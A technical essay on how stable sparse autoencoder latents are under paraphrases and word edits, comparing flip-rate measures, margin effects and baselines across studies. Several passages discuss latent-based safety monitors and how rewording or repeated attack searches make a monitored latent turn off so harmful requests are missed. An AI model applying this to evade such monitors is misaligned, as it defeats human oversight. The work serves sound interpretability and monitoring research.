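Take a ReLU latent with a pre-activation of 5 at one token and −0.5 at nineteen others. The average is −0.225, so the latent is off for the pooled vector even though it was strongly on at one token. A latent with a pre-activation of 0.1 at every token would stay on. Pooling can therefore remove latents that respond strongly to specific words while keeping those that respond weakly to everything.

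The dictionary also learned to reconstruct vectors from single tokens. An average of twenty such vectors mixes the content of many tokens and usually has a smaller norm than the individual vectors, and the encoder was not trained on inputs like this. Bolik and colleagues average vectors when they compare the model's own activations, but not when they compare latents.

### What to divide by

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of latents that are on in both versions, $n_{10}$ is the number that turn off, $n_{01}$ is the number that turn on, and $n_{00}$ is the number that are off in both. Their sum is the dictionary size, $D$. In the earlier example of a dictionary with 16,384 latents, 67 were on, 16 of those turned off and 16 others turned on. So $n_{11} = 51$, $n_{10} = n_{01} = 16$ and $n_{00} = 16{,}301$.

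| Measure | Formula | Example | If all 67 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-flip rate | $n_{10}/(n_{11}+n_{10})$ | 16/67 = 23.9% | 100% |
| On-flip rate | $n_{01}/(n_{00}+n_{01})$ | 16/16,317 = 0.10% | 0.41% |
| Hamming rate | $(n_{10}+n_{01})/D$ | 32/16,384 = 0.20% | 0.82% |
| Top-$k$ overlap, $k = 67$ | $n_{11}/k$ | 51/67 = 76.1% | 0% |
| Jaccard distance | $(n_{10}+n_{01})/(n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01})$ | 32/83 = 38.6% | 100% |

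The Hamming rate depends heavily on how many latents were never active. If a dictionary with 32,768 latents had the same 32 flips, its Hamming rate would be half as large. Comparing dictionaries of different widths by Hamming rate would therefore favour the wider ones, the opposite of what Tian and colleagues found when they tested latents individually.

The on-flip rate has the same weakness when computed across a dictionary, but it is useful for a single latent across many texts. Among texts where the latent is off, it is then the share where rewording turns the latent on. For a monitor, this is the rate of new false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% over a million harmless requests means 1,000 false alarms. Some authors instead divide on-flips by the size of the new active set, which gives 16/67 in the example, 240 times as high. Because both are called the "on-flip rate", it helps to check which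 denominator an author uses.

For most questions about an active set, the off-flip rate is the clearest choice. Bolik and colleagues call it the "lost-latent rate" and typically find values between 20% and 60% for their adjective edits. The Jaccard distance would suit these edits less well, because they expect an adjective to add latents, and the distance increases with additions that a good dictionary should make. If "shovel" has 60 latents on, and "yellow shovel" keeps all 60 and adds 20 more, the off-flip rate is zero while the Jaccard distance is 25%. But an off-flip rate can't detect a dictionary that turns on hundreds of irrelevant latents, so papers should report the number of on-flips with it.

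TopK dictionaries need more care because they limit the number of active latents to $k$. If $k$ is 50, all 50 places were in use, and the adjective brings in 10 new latents at the noun, then 10 old latents have to leave. The off-flip rate is therefore at least 20%, however good the dictionary is. Bolik and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a TopK dictionary from passing their test.

Top-$k$ overlap and Jaccard similarity (one minus the Jaccard distance) are easy to confuse. Suppose both active sets have $k$ latents and $r$ of them change. The sets share $k - r$ latents, and their union contains $k + r$. So

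$$\text{overlap} = 1 - \frac{r}{k}, \qquad \text{Jaccard similarity} = \frac{k-r}{k+r}$$

When 30% of the latents change, the overlap is 70% and the Jaccard similarity is 54%. In Li and colleagues' synonym test, 66% to 73% of the top latents remained, a Jaccard similarity of roughly 49% to 58%. Someone who compared those overlaps with another paper's Jaccard figures would see a difference in reliability that doesn't exist.

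The conversion is exact only for a single pair. If one text keeps all its latents and another keeps 40%, the mean overlap is 70%, which converts to a Jaccard similarity of 54%. But the two texts' Jaccard similarities are 100% and 25%, so their actual mean is 62.5%. Publishing the four counts for each pair lets readers compute whichever measure they prefer.

Top-$k$ overlap doesn't always measure flips, either. Li and colleagues set $k$ to the number of latents that are on for a second, unrelated text, the target of some of their attacks. If $k$ is smaller than the number of latents on for the text they are changing, a latent can drop out of the top $k$ while it is still on. If $k$ is larger, some members of the top $k$ are at zero, and their order is arbitrary.

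### Averaging over latents, instances or texts

Call each case of a latent being on in an original text an instance. The same flips can produce very different averages depending on whether every latent or every instance gets equal weight:

| Latent | Originals in which it is on | Turns off in | Off-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Rare, first | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Rare, second | 5 | 3 | 60% |

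The rate is 16% (16 out of 100) when averaged over instances and 50% when averaged over latents. The common latent supplies 90% of the instances, so it largely determines the instance average. That average is useful to someone who lists the active latents for a text and wants to know how many would stay active if the text were reworded. The latent average is the expected rate for a latent picked at random from those tested. Someone who plans to build a monitor on one latent needs that latent's own rate.

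Averaging over texts gives a third rate when active sets differ in size. If one text loses 1 of its 10 active latents and another loses 45 of its 90, the text average is 30% and the instance average is 46%. The two averages agree under TopK with a single position per text, as long as every text has $k$ active latents.

It can be hard to work out afterwards which unit a published rate was calculated over, and Huang and colleagues' paper is an example. They found rare latents less reliable than common ones, and their rate for rare latents averages over 918 instances from 148 pairs of texts. They also report that an average of 131 rare latents are on in each source text, but that would make more than 19,000 instances. The numbers are consistent if 131 is the number of different rare latents that are on in at least one source text, which gives about seven instances per latent. On that reading,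 the rate covers only 5% of the 2,599 latents that they class as rare.

Counting instances also overstates the evidence. All the latents that turn off in one pair respond to the same rewording, so they aren't independent observations. To estimate the uncertainty of an average, an analyst should resample whole pairs, which would give Huang and colleagues an effective sample size closer to 148 than to 918.

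Dictionaries of different widths can also contain different mixes of common and rare latents. Tian and colleagues therefore weighted the latents so that every dictionary had the same effective frequency distribution, and sensitivity still declined with width. Within their largest dictionary, frequency and sensitivity were almost uncorrelated (−0.06). However, Tian and colleagues had excluded latents with fewer than 15 activations in 2 million tokens, so this result doesn't extend to the rarest latents.

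Some latents don't belong in any of these averages. A latent that never fires has no off-flip rate, because the denominator is zero, and software that records zero instead will make the dictionary look better than it is. An attack's failure to turn on a dead latent, one that no input activates, is also not evidence of robustness. Li and colleagues found that the latents with the lowest activations consistently failed to turn on in their attacks, and they suspect that many of these are dead.

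Latents that are on almost everywhere cause a similar problem, because they rarely flip and carry little information about the text. If 10 of the 67 active latents in the example are always on, excluding them leaves 57 and raises the off-flip rate from 24% to 28%. An analyst should exclude both kinds of latent or report them separately, and state the firing-rate cutoffs that define them.

### Average and worst-case rates

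A latent that rarely flips under ordinary rewording can still be easy to attack. If each rewrite has a 2% chance of turning off a monitored latent, and the outcomes are independent, someone who tries 50 rewrites has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works.

Published attack rates can combine a worst case over tokens with an average over positions. For a text of $n$ tokens, Li and colleagues run $n + 1$ searches, one for each token they could replace and one for a token added at the end. Each search looks for the worst token at its position, and they report the average result across positions. If the search succeeds at 6 of the 11 positions for a ten-token text, the reported success rate is 55%, even though an attacker who can choose the position would succeed on that text.

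When an attack aims to change a whole list rather than a single latent, its success rate also depends on the similarity measure. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) show this in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* for LIME, a method that explains a text classifier's decision by ranking the words that mattered most. They replaced words with close alternatives and counted an attack as successful if the similarity between the old and new rankings fell to a chosen threshold. On descriptions of medical symptoms with a threshold of 50%, the success rate was 98% with Jaccard similarity and 8% with a version of rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list.

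Much of the 98% success rate under Jaccard similarity came from changes that no explanation could have avoided. When "vomit" becomes "puked", LIME can't keep "vomit" in its list, because the word is no longer in the text. Once Burger and colleagues gave partial credit for synonyms, the rate fell to 8%. Similarly, a latent for one particular word can't stay active on that word after an edit replaces it. Mei and Ma, and Bolik and colleagues, read latents only at words that the edit left unchanged, which removes these unavoidable flips without having to judge which words are synonyms.

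### Whether strict overlap overstates fragility

Researchers who study explanations of image classifiers have had a related argument about top-$k$ overlap. These explanations give every pixel an importance score, and the usual test compares the $k$ most important pixels before and after a small change to the image. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that this gives "a false sense of fragility", because a pixel that moves by one place counts as a complete loss. They propose to count near misses. If $S$ and $T$ are the two sets of top pixels and $N_w(T)$ contains every pixel within $w$ rows and columns of a member of $T$, one of their measures is

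$$\frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}$$

With $w = 0$, this is the ordinary overlap. On ImageNet photographs, the ordinary overlap after random noise was 26% for one common explanation method and 38% for another. Allowing misses of up to three pixels raised these figures to 71% and 79%.

The higher scores are weaker evidence than they look, although the complaint about one-pixel shifts is fair. Kamath and colleagues prove that a larger window can never lower the score, and it also makes accidental matches much more likely. A window of three pixels on each side covers 49 of the 50,176 pixels in a typical 224 × 224 ImageNet input. For two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels scattered at random, the expected overlap is about 2% under the strict measure and about 62% under the tolerant one. Important pixels tend to cluster, which lowers the 62% figure, but a score of 71% means little unless we know how much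 clustering lowers it.

They also report that 70% of people in a survey agreed with the tolerant measure. That group included people who saw no difference between the two explanations, people who saw a difference but found both relevant to the image, and people who preferred the explanation of the altered image. Only those who preferred the original explanation counted for the strict measure, so the survey's design favored the tolerant one.

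Latents have no equivalent of neighbouring pixels, because a latent's number in the dictionary is arbitrary. The nearest equivalent is a latent with a similar decoder direction. Write $d_i$ for latent $i$'s decoder column, scaled to length one, and $A$ and $B$ for the active sets before and after. A tolerant overlap would be the share of latents in $A$ that have a close match in $B$:

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\,\Big|\Big\{\, i \in A : \max_{j \in B}\, d_i \cdot d_j \ge \tau \,\Big\}\Big|$$

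With $\tau = 0.9$, for example, a latent that turned off would count as kept if another latent pointing in almost the same direction was on afterwards. This makes sense if one concept is split between two latents and a small change in wording moves the activation from one to the other. As with pixels, the score should be compared with scores for active sets from unrelated texts, since a low $\tau$ would match almost anything.

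The existing evidence gives little reason to expect that near-duplicates explain most flips. If they did, latents with a close neighbour should fail more often than isolated ones. Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between a latent's sensitivity and its similarity to its closest neighbour, and latents with closer neighbours were, if anything, slightly more sensitive. Bolik and colleagues considered a related explanation called absorption, in which a general latent such as "maths" turns off because a more specific one such as "algebra" fires instead. Latents failed in Matryoshka dictionaries, which aim to reduce absorption, in much the same way as in the others. Both tests are indirect, and computing the tolerant overlap on the same pairs would test the explanation directly.

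The right measure also depends on the use. If a researcher wants to know whether a dictionary still describes the same content, a switch between two nearly identical latents is harmless, and strict overlap overstates the change. But if a company's monitor reads only the first of those latents, the switch makes it miss the request, so strict overlap is the right measure.

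## Flips near the activation boundary and how to treat them

A latent that drops from just above its activation boundary to just below it adds as much to a flip rate as one that drops from strongly active to zero. The small drops are much more common, and excluding them can lower the flip rate by 40% or more.

### Why borderline latents flip most

Write $\mu_i$ for a latent's margin before a change and $\delta_i$ for the change in that margin. The margin afterwards is $\mu_i + \delta_i$, so a latent that was on turns off exactly when

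$$\delta_i \le -\mu_i$$

For the latent to flip, its margin has to fall by at least its original size. Under TopK, $\delta_i$ includes changes in both the boundary and the latent's own score.

Huang and colleagues turn this rule into a probability. If $\delta_i$ varies across rewordings like a normal distribution with mean $b$ and standard deviation $s$, then

$$\Pr(\text{off-flip} \mid \mu_i) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\mu_i - b}{s}\right)$$

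With $b = 0$ and $s = 1$, a latent with a margin of 0.1 turns off 46% of the time, and one with a margin of 2 turns off 2.3% of the time.

The rule is true by definition, but the assumption that large and small margins change by similar amounts could be false. If margins changed in proportion to their size, strongly active latents would flip as often as weak ones.

Huang and colleagues checked this on a public JumpReLU dictionary from Gemma Scope, with about 16,000 latents for layer 14 of Gemma 2 9B. Across 148 pairs of texts and paraphrases, they recorded 9,174 cases where a latent was on in the original. They didn't fit the formula to these data. The last column below gives the formula's result for each row's average margins with $s = 1$, which suits the first three rows.

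| Margin before | Instances | Mean margin before | Mean margin after | Off-flip rate | Formula, $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 to 0.196 | 918 | 0.10 | −0.34 | 61.8% | 63% |
| 0.196 to 0.546 | 1,376 | 0.37 | −0.02 | 48.5% | 51% |
| 0.546 to 1.411 | 2,292 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 28.6% | 29% |
| 1.411 to 3.131 | 2,294 | 2.13 | 1.68 | 11.3% | 5% |
| 3.131 to 7.584 | 1,376 | 4.70 | 3.95 | 3.8% | Under 0.01% |
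| 7.584 to 141.85 | 918 | 16.46 | 15.50 | 1.5% | Under 0.01% |

The average margin fell by 0.38 to 0.45 in each of the first four rows. Across these rows, the off-flip rate still dropped from 62% to 11%, mostly because the latents started further from the boundary. The first two rows contain a quarter of the instances and 56% of the flips.

The formula fails for strongly active latents. Even at a margin of 3.1, the bottom of the fifth row, it gives a flip rate below 1%. Either large margins vary more than small ones, or a few paraphrases remove whatever the latent responds to. The last two rows contain only about 66 of the 2,214 flips, but those flips are the hardest to dismiss as noise.

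The average fall in margin is not evidence that paraphrasing weakens latents, because the table includes only instances where the latent was on in the original. This selection favours texts where the latent's score happened to be high, and the score tends to return towards its usual level on the paraphrase. If instances were selected because the latent was on in the paraphrase, the margin would probably show a similar fall from paraphrase to original.

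Bolik and colleagues examined noun latents that had been active at an earlier layer and that an adjective turned off. In a small Gemma 3 model, about 80% of these latents had pre-activations near zero at the noun, and few had strongly negative ones. For JumpReLU dictionaries, "near zero" meant no further from zero than the threshold, and for other types it meant within 0.1. The adjective therefore seems to have let these pre-activations fall to around zero rather than pushed them far below it. This shows only that the latents finished close to the boundary, since they could have started well above it.

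A borderline flip can still cause a large change in the code under TopK and JumpReLU, because activations jump at the boundary. For example, a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 2.0 and a margin of 0.01 has an activation of 2.01, and the reconstruction loses all of it when the latent turns off. In the TopK dictionaries Li tested, the activation of a latent entering or leaving the top k typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as its score, and such latents made up most of the change in the next layer. In a ReLU dictionary, the latents that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change.

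### How k affects rare latents

Huang and colleagues ran their main experiments on TopK dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which they trained on 10 million token activations. GPT-4o wrote two paraphrases of each of 150 texts. The researchers checked these by hand, kept 295 pairs, and set aside 148 of them for validation. They averaged the residual stream over each text's tokens before encoding it, so each text has a single set of active latents.

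In one study, a latent is rare if its firing rate is between 0.5% and 5%. In a dictionary with 12,288 latents, almost three-quarters of the latents that ever fired had rates below 0.5% and fell outside every group. The study's measure, sensitivity, is one minus the off-flip rate.

To separate the effect of $k$ from the effect of width, they trained dictionaries at every combination of three widths and three values of $k$, with three random seeds each. These are the averages over widths:

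| $k$ | Sensitivity of rare latents | Off-flip rate | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 35.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 40.9% | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 50.3% | 54% |

In a near-tie, the $k$th and $(k+1)$th scores differ by less than 0.01. Width made little difference to average sensitivity, which was 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 at 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, and the error at the largest width fell from 1.35 to 0.89. Choosing a dictionary by reconstruction alone would therefore select the one whose rare latents flip most.

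Part of the effect may come from which latents count as on. Going from $k = 32$ to $k = 128$ adds as many as 96 lower-ranked latents to each active set, so the average off-flip rate can rise even if the top 32 are as stable as before. Comparing off-flip rates for only the top 32 latents in every dictionary would test this.

This contrasts with Tian and colleagues' test, in which sensitivity fell with width and rose with L0. Differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues relied mostly on each latent's strongest activations, which are far above its boundary. Huang and colleagues counted every text where the latent was on, even weakly, and a larger $k$ adds weak cases.

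The figures from Huang and colleagues only partly fit their explanation that crowding at the cutoff is to blame. When they trained the largest dictionary on 10 million tokens instead of 200,000, near-ties fell from 66.5% to 54.0%, yet the sensitivity of rare latents also fell, from 0.793 to 0.585. Near-ties were also less common at layer 10 than at layer 8, but rare latents were less sensitive at layer 10 (0.721 against 0.793). A fixed gap of 0.01 is a crude measure because dictionaries differ in the scale of their scores, and Huang and colleagues caution against comparing it across models.

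The margins of individual latents are a better guide. Huang and colleagues scored them with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen latent that turned off had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen one that stayed on (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). At layer 8, the focus of the paper, the AUROC was 0.728 in a single training run. It was higher at six other layers, ranging from 0.747 at layer 11 to 0.850 at layer 4, so the link between margin and flipping isn't limited to layer 8.

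### Whether the TopK bins include latents that were never on

Huang and colleagues also sorted the GPT-2 instances into eight bins by margin, for the dictionary with 12,288 latents and $k = 128$:

| Margin before | Flip rate | Mean rank before | Mean rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.156 | 94.1% | 120.0 | 156.3 |
| 0.156 to 0.337 | 89.6% | 104.0 | 133.4 |
| 0.337 to 0.561 | 83.0% | 87.9 | 119.5 |
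| 0.561 to 0.875 | 67.7% | 71.9 | 99.2 |
| 0.875 to 1.31 | 44.7% | 56.0 | 79.7 |
| 1.31 to 2.1 | 20.3% | 40.6 | 57.3 |
| 2.1 to 4.47 | 8.0% | 25.6 | 37.7 |
| 4.47 to 62.3 | 0.6% | 10.0 | 13.0 |

The bins seem to contain every latent that TopK selected, including some with scores at or below zero, although Huang and colleagues describe them all as active. The bins hold 37,756 instances in total, close to the 37,760 there would be if TopK selected 128 latents for each of the 295 original texts in the pairs. The mean ranks also fall in steps of about 16, from 120 to 10, as they would if the bins divided all 128 places into eighths. Because the $k$th score in these dictionaries is often negative at large $k$, some of the selected latents were probably inactive.

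Two other figures support this inference. In the fourth row, 67.7% of instances flipped. If all of those latents had left the top 128, each would have a rank of at least 129 afterwards. For the mean rank to be 99.2, the remaining third would have to average rank 37 or better, even though the row's latents started around rank 72. More likely, many of the flipped latents stayed in the top 128 with scores at or below zero. Any that already had such scores in the original text were inactive to begin with, so they didn't turn off.

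The eight bins also imply an AUROC of about 0.90, well above the 0.728 that Huang and colleagues report for the same layer, width and $k$. Including latents that were never on would raise the AUROC, because they have the lowest scores and usually remain at zero.

If the inference is right, 94.1% overstates the off-flip rate of latents that were barely on. The rate probably still falls across the bins, because the JumpReLU table shows the same trend and seems to count only latents that were on. That table has about 62 instances per pair, close to the dictionary's average L0 of 67. The sensitivities in the factorial experiment shouldn't have this problem, since Huang and colleagues define them using positive activations. Repeating the binning with the margin measured from the higher of the cutoff and zero would show whether the inference is right.

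Huang and colleagues warn that in a smaller set of examples, the original scores are often zero or negative, so these examples show latents leaving the selection but not necessarily turning off. In one, a rare latent falls from rank 128 to rank 155 when "transcends language" becomes "surpasses language barriers" in a sentence about the band BIGBANG.

### One configuration with several baselines

The sensitivity of rare latents in the unmodified dictionary with 12,288 latents and $k = 128$ also varies between the paper's tables. It is 0.585 in the main comparison, 0.467 on a held-out set of 1,712 pairs and 0.454 in an appendix table.

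Huang and colleagues explain that the 0.467 comes from testing the same five trained dictionaries on different texts. Changing the texts therefore moved the rate by almost 12 points. The standard errors for these figures, about 0.01 to 0.02, reflect only differences between training runs, so they are of little use for estimating how the rate would vary with other texts.

They don't explain the 0.454. The appendix table has the same number of training runs, reconstruction error and share of near-ties as the main comparison, and according to its caption, the evaluation procedure is the same. The discrepancy affects one of their conclusions. When they trained dictionaries to have a wider gap at the cutoff, the sensitivity of rare latents was 0.428 in the main table, 15.6 points below that table's baseline, and 0.424 in the appendix, only 3 points below the baseline there.

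The factorial experiment's averages imply another figure for this configuration, about 0.49, if the effects of width and $k$ are additive. This gap is less puzzling, because the effects may not be additive and the factorial used three seeds instead of five. It is safer to compare figures within a single table than between tables.

### Training dictionaries to flip less

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce flips by adding a penalty during training. For each pair, the method takes the latents that are on for the original text and checks their scores on the paraphrase. It also computes a smooth average $B$ of the eight paraphrase scores just below the cutoff. A latent with paraphrase score $p'_i$ then incurs the penalty

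$$\max\big(0,\; 0.01 - (p'_i - B)\big)$$

The penalty is zero once the latent scores at least 0.01 above its closest competitors. They call the method pairwise rank stabilization.

On the validation set, it raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.585 to 0.707. Its settings were chosen on that same set, which can exaggerate a gain, so the held-out result is better evidence. Sensitivity there rose from 0.467 to 0.555, so the off-flip rate fell from 53.3% to 44.5%. Reconstruction error barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.888. All 16 settings tried improved on the validation baseline, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice.

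Widening the gap at the cutoff worked much worse. It halved the share of near-ties, but reconstruction error quadrupled and almost a quarter of the latents stopped firing. Rank stabilization left the share of near-ties unchanged at 54.4%, so its benefit came from keeping particular latents above the cutoff rather than from reducing near-ties.

The gain didn't carry over to every model. On Gemma 2 9B, sensitivity went from 0.647 to 0.639, which could be noise, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B it rose only from 0.929 to 0.946. Huang and colleagues suggest that the method had less to fix in Gemma because near-ties were rarer there (about 19%). But rare latents in Gemma turned off for 35% of paraphrases, so there were still many flips to prevent. Crowding at the cutoff may not be the main cause of flips in that model.

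A penalty that keeps latents on could also make them less selective, which is why Huang and colleagues included a control with mismatched paraphrases.

### Ways to handle borderline flips

The simplest treatment is to report the off-flip rate for each margin bin, as in the JumpReLU table. This keeps all the data and shows whether strongly active latents flip. However, it doesn't give a single summary number, and each bin needs many instances for a stable rate. The margins also need comparable units, because a margin of 0.5 may be large for one latent and small for another. Dividing each latent's margin by the standard deviation of its changes under paraphrase would help, but estimating that standard deviation requires a separate set of pairs.

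#### Requiring a minimum margin

Many analysts will still want one number, and a minimum margin is an easy way to get one that excludes borderline cases. The rate then covers only latents that began at least that far above their boundary. The JumpReLU table gives these results:

| Minimum margin before | Instances kept | Off-flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 24.1% |
| 0.196 | 90% | 19.9% |
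| 0.546 | 75% | 14.2% |
| 1.411 | 50% | 7.1% |
| 3.131 | 25% | 2.9% |
| 7.584 | 10% | 1.5% |

Leaving out the two bins nearest the threshold lowers the rate from about 24% (2,214 of 9,174) to about 14% (980 of 6,880). The two rates measure different things, and neither is the true rate. An author who chose the minimum after seeing the data could report almost any rate between 24% and 1.5%. It is better to fix the minimum in advance and to publish the filtered rate with the unfiltered rate and the share of instances removed.

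Requiring a minimum margin can hide real fragility. Suppose a monitor relies on a latent that is on for 100 harmful requests, with a margin of about 0.3 for 80 of them and above 2 for the other 20. Rewording the requests turns the latent off for 40 of the 80 and 1 of the 20. The off-flip rate is 41% over all 100 requests, but a minimum margin of 0.5 lowers it to 5% by excluding the 80 requests where the latent is more likely to turn off. The monitor still misses 41 requests.

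A fixed minimum can also distort comparisons. If raising $k$ fills the active set with borderline latents, the minimum removes more instances from the dictionary with the larger $k$, which makes the two dictionaries look more alike than they are. The same problem affects comparisons between rare and common latents if the rare ones tend to have smaller margins.

#### Separate on and off thresholds

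Applying a minimum margin size on both sides of the activation boundary creates a dead band. With a minimum of $c$, a latent counts as having turned off only if its margin goes from at least $c$ to $-c$ or lower. The two limits can also differ, like those of a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 to avoid repeated switching.

This removes flips in which the score barely crosses the boundary. In the JumpReLU table, the average margin in the nearest bin fell only to −0.34. Under the formula with $s = 1$, counting an off-flip only if the margin falls to −0.5 or below would reduce that bin's expected off-flip rate from 63% to 44%.

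But a latent inside the band is neither on nor off, so the analyst has to decide how to count it. Counting it as unchanged lowers the flip rate, while dropping it from the denominator can raise the rate. Reporting a third category, "undecided", avoids both problems. The band also differs from the dictionary's own activation rule. When a JumpReLU latent's margin goes from 0.1 to −0.1, the decoder still loses the latent's entire activation, even if the analyst reports no flip. A dead band is therefore better suited to a monitor that will use two thresholds than to a test of the dictionary itself.

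Li uses a similar band to mark uncertain predictions. He predicts how an intervention at one layer will move the scores at the next, then bounds the error in each prediction. A latent's predicted state is safe if its predicted margin is larger than its own error bound plus the largest bound among latents on the other side of the cutoff. Otherwise the latent stays undecided. In his tests, the check accepted 59% to 87% of predicted states, and none of those was wrong. The band's width comes from the estimated error, so it is less arbitrary than a round number. But it grows with the square of the intervention's size, so large interventions leave more latents undecided.

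#### Using a ranking score

AUROC doesn't require a cutoff, but it measures how well margins predict flips, not how often flips happen. A dictionary that loses 5% of its active latents can have the same AUROC as one that loses 60%, so a report that gives AUROC should also give an off-flip rate. AUROC also depends on which latents are in the sample, as the difference between 0.728 and 0.90 probably illustrates.

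Margins better predict which latents will enter the active set after an intervention when they are combined with predicted changes in score. Li compared different rankings by picking a specified number of latents from each. Picking the latents closest to the cutoff was right 43% of the time, while combining margins with predicted changes in score was right 85% of the time. Latents with the largest predicted increases almost never entered, presumably because most of them started too far below the cutoff.

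### When a latent provably cannot flip

A theoretical result offers a less arbitrary way to choose a minimum margin. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, studied an older kind of encoder that finds the code for each input by solving an optimization problem called the Lasso:

$$z = \arg\min_{z}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

$D$ is the dictionary, with unit-length columns $d_i$, and $\lambda$ controls how sparse the code is. The residual $r = x - Dz$ is the part of the input that the code fails to reconstruct. At the solution, $|d_i \cdot r|$ equals $\lambda$ for every latent in use and is at most $\lambda$ for the others, so $\lambda - |d_i \cdot r|$ measures how far an unused latent is from turning on. The encoder gap $\tau_s$ is the $(s+1)$th smallest of these distances, so all but $s$ latents are at least $\tau_s$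 away.

Sulam and colleagues prove that adding a disturbance of length at most $\nu$ to the input moves the reconstruction by at most $\nu$. The changes in the input and the reconstruction can together raise $|d_i \cdot r|$ by at most $2\nu$, so if $\tau_s > 2\nu$, all but $s$ latents stay off.

This covers on-flips only. For off-flips, another of their results helps. Under the same condition, the whole code moves by at most

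$$\frac{\nu}{\sqrt{1 - \eta_s}}$$

where $\eta_s$ measures how far any $s$ columns of the dictionary are from being perpendicular to one another. A latent whose activation is larger than this can't reach zero, so the bound works like a minimum margin.

The guarantee holds only if the gap is positive, the Lasso problem has a unique solution and $\eta_s < 1$. The last condition is demanding. If two latents have decoder directions with a cosine similarity of 0.99, $\eta_s$ is at least 0.99 and the bound is at least $10\nu$. Sulam and colleagues ran their synthetic tests on a dictionary with 120 columns in 100 dimensions, whereas the largest GPT-2 dictionaries in Huang and colleagues' experiments had 12,288 columns in 768 dimensions. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that language-model dictionaries necessarily violate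 a related condition, which limits the correlation between active and inactive latents. They also argue that Lasso codes become unstable when decoder directions overlap heavily.

A simpler guarantee holds for ReLU and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders, which don't solve the Lasso problem for each input. Their scores are linear in $x$, so moving $x by a distance $\nu$ changes latent $i$'s score by at most $\|w_i\|\nu$, where $w_i$ is the latent's encoder row. An active latent whose margin exceeds this bound can't turn off, regardless of the rest of the dictionary.

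This guarantee is too cautious to use as a minimum margin for paraphrases, because it assumes that the activation moves straight along the latent's encoder direction. A movement of the same length in a random direction in 768 dimensions typically changes the score about 28 times less. The guarantee is still useful for checking the software. If a ReLU or JumpReLU latent appears to turn off even though its margin was larger than $\|w_i\|$ times the distance the activation moved, the measurement contains an error.

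## Baselines from chance, neurons and plain directions

Anything that is only occasionally on will sometimes turn off when a text changes, so an off-flip rate of 24% doesn't by itself show that latents are fragile. A baseline measures how many flips would have happened anyway. The simplest baseline leaves the text unchanged.

### Measuring the same thing twice

Encoding the same text twice with the same hardware and settings normally produces no flips. A different batch size or number format can produce a few, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can depend on the batch. A latent can then flip if its margin is smaller than the rounding error. An analyst can measure this effect by encoding the original texts once with the main experiment's settings and once one at a time in 32-bit precision, then counting the flips between the two runs.

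Rounding probably adds little to most off-flip rates. In the JumpReLU dictionary that Huang and colleagues tested, a tenth of the active latents had margins below 0.196. If those margins are evenly spread between 0 and 0.196, rounding errors of up to 0.01 could turn off at most about 0.5% of the active latents, while paraphrases turned off 24%.

Rounding matters more for a measure that counts a text as changed if its active set differs at all. In Huang and colleagues' TopK dictionaries with $k = 128$, the scores on either side of the cutoff were less than 0.01 apart for 54% of texts. If both scores are positive, a small rounding error can swap the two latents. The swap turns off less than 1% of the active set, but the text still counts as changed.

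Sampling is a larger source of noise. An evaluation's seed, the number that starts the program's random choices, can determine which texts and latents are tested. Huang and colleagues also generated their paraphrases with GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the output partly random, so a second request would have produced different wording.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* measured this kind of noise for SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, by running each test five times with different seeds on one fixed Gemma Scope dictionary. The most stable tests had a standard deviation of 0.2% of the average score. One of the noisiest, which removes 50 latents and checks whether only the intended classifier gets worse, had an average score of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021, or 23% of the average. SAEBench doesn't include flip rates, so these figures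 can't serve as error bars for flip rates, but they show that noise has to be measured for each metric.

The audit also gives a formula for the smallest reliable difference between two scores that each come from a single run. If $s$ is the standard deviation over five runs, the difference has to exceed

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both scores, and $t_{0.025,4} \approx 2.78$ accounts for estimating $s$ from only five runs. If repeated off-flip rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, two dictionaries need to differ by about four points for the difference to be reliable. Averaging five runs for each dictionary lowers this to about 1.8 points. For the SAEBench test that removes 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is 0.083, almost as large as the test's average score.

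This only works if the repeats are independent, so the audit turned off activation caching. Reusing saved data from the first run would have made the later runs look too similar. More varied data also seems to lower the standard deviation. It was 0.001 for a probing test with 113 datasets and 0.009 for an older version with five, although the newer test also fits its classifiers more carefully.

Repeated evaluation is enough for a claim about one public dictionary, but a claim about a type of dictionary also requires several training runs, because a new training seed produces different latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) studies this separate kind of stability by estimating how likely each latent is to reappear in a newly trained dictionary. The SAEBench audit trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and only 7 of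 34 scores separated the variants with confidence. On several of the other scores, the best variant was different for each seed.

### Chance and mismatched paraphrases

A latent can stay on after a paraphrase just because it is on for many texts. If a latent with firing rate $p$ is on for one text, it will be on for an unrelated text with probability about $p$, so its off-flip rate by chance is about $1 - p$.

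The chance level for a whole active set is higher than the average firing rate, because common latents appear in more active sets. If latent $i$ has firing rate $p_i$, the expected share of active latents that are also on for an unrelated text, averaged over instances, is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}$$

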